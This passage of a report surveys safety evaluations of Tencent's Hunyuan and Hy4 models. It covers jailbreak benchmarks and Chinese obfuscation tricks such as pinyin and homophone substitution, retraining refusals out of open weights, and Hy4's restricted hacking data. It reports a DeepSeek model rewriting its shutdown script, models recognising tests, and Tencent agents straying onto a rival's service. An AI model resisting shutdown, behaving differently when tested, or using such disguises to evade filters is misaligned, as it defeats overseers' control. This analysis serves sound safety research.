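| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 48.65 | 45.82 | 85.27% | 51.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 32.87 | 65.38 | 99.29% | 33.75 |

The first- and fourth-ranked models in this table are both from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and the first is much smaller. Gao and colleagues found that models generally became safer with size, but only up to a point. The largest Qwen3 model tended to treat malicious requests as if they had a legitimate purpose, which the researchers call an "always-help" tendency. Hunyuan-T1's profile is close to that model's, though the study doesn't establish that the cause is the same.

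About a sixth of Hunyuan-T1's reasoning was directly harmful, compared with 3% for the best Qwen3 model and 23% for the largest DeepSeek-R1. Harmful reasoning was strongly correlated with harmful answers across the 19 models (about 0.92).

Hunyuan-T1 explicitly refused only one harmful question in five, but this low rate makes it look less safe than it is. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, I cannot answer", so they missed answers that steered the user towards something harmless without such a phrase. Hunyuan-T1 seems to have given many such answers. If the published harm figure is a simple percentage of the maximum, its answers averaged only about 0.6 on a harm scale from 0 to 3.

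The practicality measure has a similar flaw. It leaves out ethics, so clear instructions for securing an email account would raise a model's risk exposure. Hunyuan-T1 scored worse than Moonshot's Kimi on these two measures, refusals and practicality, and slightly better on safety awareness. I would put little weight on the three-point gap between the models.

The judge, GPT-4o, was more reliable. Gao and colleagues checked it against 35 people, who agreed with it 98.86% of the time about which of two answers was riskier. However, choosing the riskier of two answers is easier than scoring one on its own, and a judge could rank every pair correctly but still score all the answers too leniently.

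### Questions in Chinese

Two other studies tested Hunyuan with Chinese material. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) used a set of harmful questions called CNSafe and a jailbreak version of it. On the plain questions, DeepSeek-V3 ranked fourth of five standard chatbots for safety, ahead only of ByteDance's Doubao, so Hunyuan-turbo-latest must have been safer, as were the models from Moonshot and Alibaba. On the jailbreak version, DeepSeek-V3's risk was on average 66.8% higher than that of the other Chinese models.

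The comparison may make Hunyuan look better than it is. "Latest" in the name suggests that the researchers used whichever version Tencent was serving at the time, possibly with a content filter in front of it. Nobody can repeat the test once Tencent replaces that version.

*CSSBench* (2026) tests ten small models, including Hunyuan versions with 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. It disguises harmful questions in ways that only work in Chinese or are especially useful there. One method replaces characters with pinyin, their spelling in Latin letters, so that a filter looking for the characters for "bomb" would miss "zhadan". Others substitute characters that sound the same, mix in symbols, or insert invisible characters. The benchmark also uses borderline questions to check whether a model refuses too much.

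Models that seemed safe on plain questions often became much easier to attack with these disguises. The Hunyuan models changed less than most. The published figures, which appear to compare disguised with plain questions, show an average rise of 12% for the smallest Hunyuan model and falls of 6% and 5% for the other two. Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model rose by 40%. A small change is reassuring only if the model was safe to begin with, and a small model may also fail to understand a disguised question.

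Automatic judges encounter the same disguises when they grade the answers. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) introduces a Chinese question set for testing both the judges and the models.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia wrote a framework for managing frontier risks that sets two limits for each danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while crossing the "red line" means suspending its development.

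The laboratory applies the framework in a series of reports. One of them, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), evaluates 13 models, including Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct. This open-weight model has 80 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time. Because it is mid-sized (Moonshot's model on the same list has 1,000 billion parameters), the results are weak evidence about Tencent's strongest model.

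The February 2026 edition covers cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. In the first cyber test, an agent must break into a server and find a hidden string of text. A second test uses 32 simulated environments to see whether an agent can find a flaw and turn it into a working attack without help.

In the break-in test, models solved many easy and medium tasks but consistently failed tasks that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They rarely recovered from a mistake, so they tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all. A harness like Xuanwu's Atuin can partly make up for this weakness, so the results may understate what a skilled team could do with the same models.

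Not every test covered every model; the persuasion experiment, for example, included ten. The edition has no new biology or chemistry tests, so it can't confirm or contradict Concordia's finding about Hunyuan.

When Liu and colleagues trained models further on data that was only 1% to 5% flawed, the models became dishonest on other subjects too. This matters for any company that releases its model weights. People who download a Hunyuan model, for example, can retrain it on data Tencent never sees and may accidentally damage it in this way.

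### The gap after Hy3

The laboratory considered only models available by 31 January 2026, almost three months before Tencent released the Hy3 preview. There has been little time for a careful study of Hy4, whose finished weights came out on 20 November, but the Hy3 weights have been public since July.

The closest thing to an outside frontier-risk test of Hy4 is BB Arena's hacking exercises, which measured the model's skill but not whether it would refuse to help a criminal. Tencent said it had limited Hy4's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data amid hacking fears* (2026). No outsider has published a check of how well that limit worked.

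Other Chinese developers have received more outside attention. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight companies on their safety practices in December 2025. It gave Zhipu and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus, but did not grade Tencent.

DeepSeek also paid Concordia AI for an outside test of its model. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI, but not with Hy4. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance. Tencent could commission the same kind of study.

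### Filters, bare weights and persistent attackers

The DeepSeek study also suggests what the Hunyuan tests may have missed. Concordia tested the DeepSeek model with and without guardrails, the extra protections around it. Guardrails raised its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points out of 100, depending on the subject. In tests of whether it would accept being switched off, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

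Other researchers have seen the same effect with jailbreaks. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) tested 19 attack methods and found that attacks usually succeeded more often on models the researchers could run themselves than on hosted ones. Some of the difference came from the hosted services' filters, which blocked attacks before the model could give a harmful answer.

Gao and colleagues tested closed models through their official interfaces, so Hunyuan-T1's score probably includes the effect of any filter Tencent had in place. Downloaded weights don't come with those filters, so the scores for Hunyuan-A13B and the three small models are a better guide to open weights. For the same reason, a test of Hy3 or Hy4 through Tencent's own service would show only how safe the service is.

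The Hunyuan results from *SafeRBench* and the Chinese studies come from prepared questions, so a persistent attacker who adapts to the model's behaviour would probably do better than these results suggest. When Concordia used jailbreaks that adapted in this way, DeepSeek's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points.

### Familiar questions and hidden ability

Most of these tests draw on public questions, which can end up in a model's training data by accident or because a developer wants a better score. A model may then refuse the exact question from the benchmark but answer the same request in different words. Concordia checked for such contamination in its DeepSeek study. Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In the same study, Concordia found that the model often recognised two common tests of misbehaviour as tests, and warned that their results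 needed careful interpretation.

Refusals can instead make capability scores too low. If a model declines to answer a question about a dangerous pathogen, the test may count the refusal as a lack of knowledge. Concordia looked through its logs for such cases, but a benchmark that only counts correct answers would miss them.

This could make a dangerous open-weight model look harmless. Suppose a model refuses so often that it scores 50 for capability and 80 for safety. By the formula above, its index is 10. Someone then downloads it and trains away the refusals, which lowers its safety score to 10 and reveals its true capability score of 70. Its index is now 63, although it has learned nothing new about biology.

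## What does the Hy4 safety evaluation cover and omit?

Since anyone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, Tencent tried to limit what Hy4 learned. It kept material that teaches how to attack computers out of the training data, tested the finished model for hacking and biological risks, and published a safety evaluation card with the weights on 20 November 2026. Tencent published nothing comparable with Hy3. But the tests it has described for Hy4 deal almost entirely with misuse by people, and hardly at all with what the model might do on its own.

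### What Tencent has disclosed

The card gives Tencent's evaluation methods, results and known risks, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4正式开源，覆盖四大开源社区* (2026). Neither that article nor TechNode's includes any of the results. The details here come from Tencent's statements at the 4 November launch and press reports about them, not from the card itself, which may cover more.

The fullest account is *腾讯Hy4开眼了* (2026) by 智东西, a Chinese technology site that had early access to the model. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, adds some details about the testing.

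| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard in training | offensive material left out | none described |
| Test | not named | planning open-ended experiments, with experts reading records of the model's work |
| Compared with | not stated | leading models |
| Threshold | not stated | a "high-risk" level, not defined |
| Result | no sign of heightened risk | strong basic knowledge, limited ability to plan workable experiments |
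| Testers | Tencent's security staff | Tencent's own experts |
| Outside review | none mentioned | none mentioned |

Tencent disclosed much more about Hy4's usefulness than about its safety. It recruited 213 professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, for a blind test on 579 real financial tasks. It published the scores of four models, with Hy4 first at 3.04 and a DeepSeek model second at 2.97. Similar figures for biology would show how far Hy4 is from the high-risk level, and outside biologists could have checked them.

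The Hunyuan team also presented the card as continuing its practice of disclosing safety information with each release, according to 凤凰网. But the model cards for Hy3 and for the August preview of Hy4 have no safety sections. Tencent may have meant the smaller Hy4 Flash, whose weights came out shortly before.

### The lessons Tencent left out

A proof of concept shows that a program has a flaw. For example, a researcher might make a damaged picture that crashes an image viewer. An exploit uses the flaw to carry out an attack. In this case, an attacker might make a picture that causes the viewer to run the attacker's commands.

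Tencent kept training data on proofs of concept and on fixing flaws. It filtered out data on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026).

This is a reasonable place to draw the line, because defenders need a proof of concept to confirm a flaw and check the repair. But attackers need one too, so Hy4's "defensive" data could also make it better at the first half of an attack. The CyberGym benchmark, on which Xuanwu's Atuin solved about 84% of tasks, tests the ability to produce these proofs of concept.

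The limit also has drawbacks for defenders. Analysts use reverse engineering to find out what malware does, and Tencent's own Yunding Lab runs a contest for agents that carry out penetration tests.

Some reports overstate the result. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), an AI-written summary of South China Morning Post reporting, says Tencent removed Hy4's ability to hack. According to 智东西, Tencent claims only that it tried to avoid increasing the model's offensive ability. A model can learn a good deal about attacks from ordinary programming and general text about computers. Hy4 Flash solved some of BB Arena's hacking exercises, though it's unclear whether Tencent limited Hy4 Flash's training data in the same way.

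It is also unclear whether Tencent removed the material from the pre-training data or only from the later examples and exercises. Exploits are fairly easy to remove from the later set, but removing them from the pre-training data means finding every hacking tutorial in a large part of the internet.

The difference matters because Tencent also released the pre-trained base model, as it did with Hunyuan-Large, and base models have little or no refusal training. If Tencent filtered only the later examples, neither filtering nor refusal training protects the base model.

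The security staff found no sign of heightened risk, but this result is also hard to interpret because the published statements do not specify the baseline, which could have been Hy4's preview, other open models, or what an attacker can do without AI. Nor do the statements describe the software around the model during the test. On CyberGym, changing such software made a difference of about 15 points with the same model.

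### Could someone teach Hy4 the missing lessons?

Like Hy3, Hy4 was released under the Apache 2.0 licence with resources for fine-tuning. Someone could therefore collect the material Tencent left out and train the model further on it.

The strongest evidence that the effects of leaving out data can survive this comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from a training collection and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on such text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 books, far better than models with safeguards added after pre-training. Filtering did not reduce the models' performance in other subjects.

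However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. An agent with a search tool can find documents and add them to its own prompt, so filtering protects less when the missing information is online.

The result may not hold for hacking. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the models in the experiment, and Tencent trained it heavily in programming. Someone who already programs well can learn to write exploits much faster than a beginner. A computer can also check immediately whether an exploit works, whereas testing a dangerous biological procedure takes a laboratory. A developer can therefore let the model practise hacking and reward its successes.

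Tencent therefore seems to have applied the method where the evidence for it is weaker. It has not described any filtering of biological data, and its own experts found that Hy4 has a strong grasp of basic biology. Chang also links the limit on cybersecurity data to biological misuse, but leaving out that data would do very little to prevent such misuse.

Before releasing a model, a developer can test how dangerous retraining could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its high-risk level. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it did test the version an attacker would make. Tencent has not mentioned a similar experiment with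 Hy4.

Hy4's size offers some protection, since the model takes up about 770 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. Tencent's instructions for running the preview, which is the same size, use eight graphics processors, and retraining takes considerably more equipment. Most hobbyists don't have access to that much hardware, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could rent it.

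An attacker can also choose a different model. The limit will matter more if other developers adopt it. Moonshot restricted the offensive abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Techkoll reports that leading Chinese companies are doing the same after several hacking incidents.

### The biology audit

Tencent says Hy4's biological abilities are well below high-risk thresholds, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). 智东西 reports that the company's experts read records of the model's work and concluded that it knew basic biology well but had limited ability to turn that knowledge into experiments someone could carry out. They found no evidence that it significantly lowered the barrier to causing biological or chemical harm.

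Examining the model's plans makes more sense than counting correct answers, because a person can know a lot about viruses without being able to grow one. The experts may well be right, but Tencent has not disclosed how many records they read, how they chose them, or whether the model had search tools and several attempts.

Tencent also points out that Hy4 is clearly behind the leading models at planning experiments. This would be reassuring if the leading models were safe, but if they have already crossed a dangerous level, Hy4 could be close to it.

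Whether a model lowers the barrier depends on the people using it, so the most direct test gives a task to two groups of beginners, one with the model and one with only a search engine. Tencent describes no such test. Even this test can be inconclusive if the groups are small. Suppose each has 30 people, and six succeed with the model against three without it. The model may have doubled the success rate, but so small a difference could easily be chance. A researcher could truthfully report "no significant effect" without having shown that the model is safe.

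Tencent says Hy4 developed HyCell, a model that represents the state of individual cells, using Hyra 2.0, the company's software for research agents. 智东西 reports that HyCell matched the leading model of its type on seven cell datasets it had not been trained on, with about a fourteenth of the parameters. HyCell is a research tool and nothing about it suggests a weapon, but it shows that Hy4 can do more in biology with good software around it. It's unclear whether the safety experts tested Hy4 with such software.

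Days after the launch, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, warned that AI would soon reach a critical threshold in biology. Yao expected this to speed up the search for new drugs but also to create risks of biological weapons and new pandemics. BigGo Finance, which reported the warning, also mentions a safety report backed by large Chinese technology companies that raised a similar concern about AI's growing ability to design pathogens.

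Yao does not think closing off models is the answer, according to the headline of a Decoder report that Techkoll links to. Open release benefits researchers, and closed models can be misused too. But someone who expects AI to cross a dangerous threshold soon, and still favours open weights, needs a way to decide which models are safe to release. This is more pressing for Tencent than for most developers because Concordia AI found that biological risk was rising steeply in earlier Hunyuan models.

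### A preview that helped to build itself

Tencent released the preview of Hy4 in August, two months before it announced the limit on cybersecurity data. It said the model had taken part in its own development, in an early-stage loop of recursive self-improvement, and reported a 31.8% gain in throughput. With that gain, a training system would finish the same job in about 24% less time.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better system, which then helps build a still better one. In November Tencent described Hy4 as entering the next stage. According to 智东西, Hy4 found and fixed bottlenecks over several rounds in the software that trains smaller models of the same design, which raised training throughput by 20.1%. The percentages may refer to different systems, so they don't show whether self-improvement is speeding up or slowing down.

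An AI that speeds up training software is a long way from one that designs its successor unaided. Engineers can measure the gain, check that the resulting model is as good as before, and reverse the change. However, whoever alters the training software can also affect what a model learns. Tencent's 2020 threat matrix lists tampering with training code as an attack, on the assumption that a human does it. An agent that optimises the code has the same access and could cause damage by mistake. Tencent has not described who reviews Hy4's changes or which parts of the system it cannot touch.

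Tencent's model card, *Hy4 Preview*, has no safety section and reports no safety tests. Its listed limitations include the model reasoning longer than necessary and checking its own work too much. Tencent explains the early release by writing, "we would rather ship early and hear what breaks".

Waiting for users to complain and then improving the next version is a sensible way to handle clumsy reasoning, but a bad way to handle dangerous abilities in open weights, because Tencent can't recall the copies. Tencent may have run safety tests that it did not publish, but the model card would have been the obvious place to report them.

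It is also unclear whether the limit on hacking data applied to the preview. According to its card, Tencent built training data with its top experts, including security experts, around their everyday tasks. For some security experts, those tasks include reverse engineering and penetration testing. Tencent may have excluded such tasks in August too, but it didn't announce the limit until November. The preview has the same number of parameters and the same licence as the final model, and the later restriction doesn't affect copies already in circulation.

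### The agents on Amap

In October 2026 Tencent disclosed that some AI agents it had been using to test other companies' models had behaved unexpectedly. According to InternetUA, agents linked to Tencent Cloud looked for information on Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba, while browsing web pages.

Tencent stressed that the activity did not come from its own Hunyuan models. An internal review found no evidence that the agents had deliberately targeted Amap or coordinated with one another. The company promised to control agents' internet access more tightly and monitor them more closely.

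The promised changes are the right kind, because a block on unapproved websites works even if the model inside the agent misbehaves. However, the public account omits the models' names, the number of requests, how long it took anyone to notice and Alibaba's version of events. Looking something up on a map is harmless, but a large number of automated requests to a competitor can look like an attack or an attempt to copy its data, which may be why Tencent denied any targeting.

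Even on Tencent's account, this was a failure to contain agents during testing. It could happen without an attacker or any hostile aim on the agents' part, so Zhuque's simulated attacks could easily miss such a case. If Tencent tests Hy4 on the same systems, Hy4's conduct there depends on the same controls.

About three weeks later, Hy4 became the first Hunyuan model that can operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Testers at 智东西 had it summarise the messages in a WeChat group and, without help, post comments under an article. They concluded that it rarely acted without authorisation in office work. When a website blocked a file because of the user's location, Hy4 gathered the information elsewhere and told the user about the restriction.

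This is good behaviour, but the journalist's trial covered only a handful of friendly tasks, none involving a page with hidden instructions. Hy4 now reads images and screens as well as text, so an attacker could put a malicious instruction in a picture, or alter a picture so the model misreads it, as Keen's researchers did with the Tesla's cameras. Tencent did not mention tests against either attack in its launch statements.

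### Honesty about mathematics

Tencent has published more about Hy4's honesty than about any other aspect of its behaviour. On 4 December it reported testing the model on 140 open problems in mathematics. In one test, Hy4 settled Hammer's problem, a 65-year-old question in geometry, by constructing two different shapes that produce identical X-ray data from two points. In its seven other attempts at the problem, Hy4 reported that it had not found a solution.

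According to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4数学推理轨迹* (2026), Hy4 succeeded in 26.4% of attempts. Of the solutions it claimed, 9.5% were wrong, compared with 14.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 19.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When it failed, it reported the failure 95.7% of the time.

The figures are roughly consistent. In 1,000 attempts, Hy4 would solve about 264 problems and fail on 736. It would wrongly claim success in 4.3% of the failures, or about 32 cases. The 9.5% figure implies about 28 cases, and the difference may arise because the two percentages count unclear answers differently.

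Tencent also published Hy4's complete reasoning on the 52 problems it solved, so that mathematicians can check each step. Few safety disclosures show outsiders this much. But the reasoning on the 88 problems it didn't solve would have been more useful for studying dishonesty, because a model that never solves a problem has more opportunities to pretend that it did.

The press release for the launch gives two more figures for the finished model and its preview:

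| Internal test | Hy4 preview | Hy4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 12.95% | 7.2% |
| Errors from unsupported assumptions | 23.1% | 5.6% |

The improvement helps anyone who relies on the answers. But these tests measure mistakes, not deception, which means misleading someone to gain something. A model might admit that a proof is incomplete and still hide that it had broken a rule if telling the truth meant losing a reward or being shut down. Testing for deception requires a situation in which the model would benefit from lying.

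### The risks that remain

The first seven rows below are the seven areas in Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's frontier risk framework. The last three are safeguards or factors that affect how much anyone can trust a test.

| Risk or safeguard | What Tencent has reported for Hy4 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | in-house tests, no scores |
| Biological and chemical harm | in-house audit, no scores |
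| Persuasion and manipulation | no test |
| Deception and scheming | honesty and error rates, but no test where lying pays |
| Uncontrolled AI research | gains in ability, no safety test |
| Self-replication | no test |
| Collusion between agents | no test |
| Awareness of being tested | no test |
| Threshold that would stop a release | a high-risk level in biology, undefined |
| Monitoring after release | promised for the cloud agents after the Amap incident |

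The card may fill some of these gaps, but if Tencent tested for loss of control, it left those tests out of its public summary, which highlights only cybersecurity and biology. Reuters presents the limits on hacking data as part of an effort to prevent loss of control. The limits would help a little, because an agent that escaped its operators could do less damage if it were bad at breaking into systems, but they don't reduce the chance that it would try.

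Some of the missing tests matter more for Hy4 than for an ordinary chatbot. Persuasion testing is one, because Hy4 can write and post comments on its own and Tencent runs a messaging service with more than a billion users.

The usual question about self-replication is whether a model could steal its own weights and set up a copy on another computer. Hy4's weights are public, so an agent running on it could just download them, but it would still need to obtain a machine with several expensive processors and keep paying for it. Hy4 Flash is smaller and presumably easier to run, so it is the more natural candidate for a test.

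If Hy4 recognises tests, as DeepSeek's model did in Concordia's study, it may act more carefully during them than in actual use, which would affect every other result. Testers can look for signs of this recognition in the model's reasoning. Tencent evidently keeps full records of that reasoning, since it published some for mathematics.

Tencent's reference to high-risk thresholds implies that it has set them, and outsiders need to know where they are and what happens when a model crosses one. In the framework's terms, a model "well below high risk" could be short of the yellow line, where stronger safeguards begin, or already past it. Being past it is a real possibility in biology and chemistry, where an earlier edition of the Shanghai laboratory's tests couldn't rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone.

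Tencent released Hy4's weights 16 days after launching the model. Until then, Hy4 was available only through Tencent's products and other hosted services, where operators can watch for abuse and switch off accounts. A developer can use such a period to look for dangerous behaviour and hold back the weights if it finds any. Tencent has not said whether it did this, or what would have made it delay the release.

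Once Tencent releases the weights, it can't monitor private copies. It could track published modifications, retest the most capable ones, and give researchers a way to report dangerous abilities, but it has announced no such plan. It intends to keep enlarging both stages of training, so its next model will probably be closer to whatever limit it has set for dangerous abilities. Tencent could publish that limit before training starts, when it has no results to defend.
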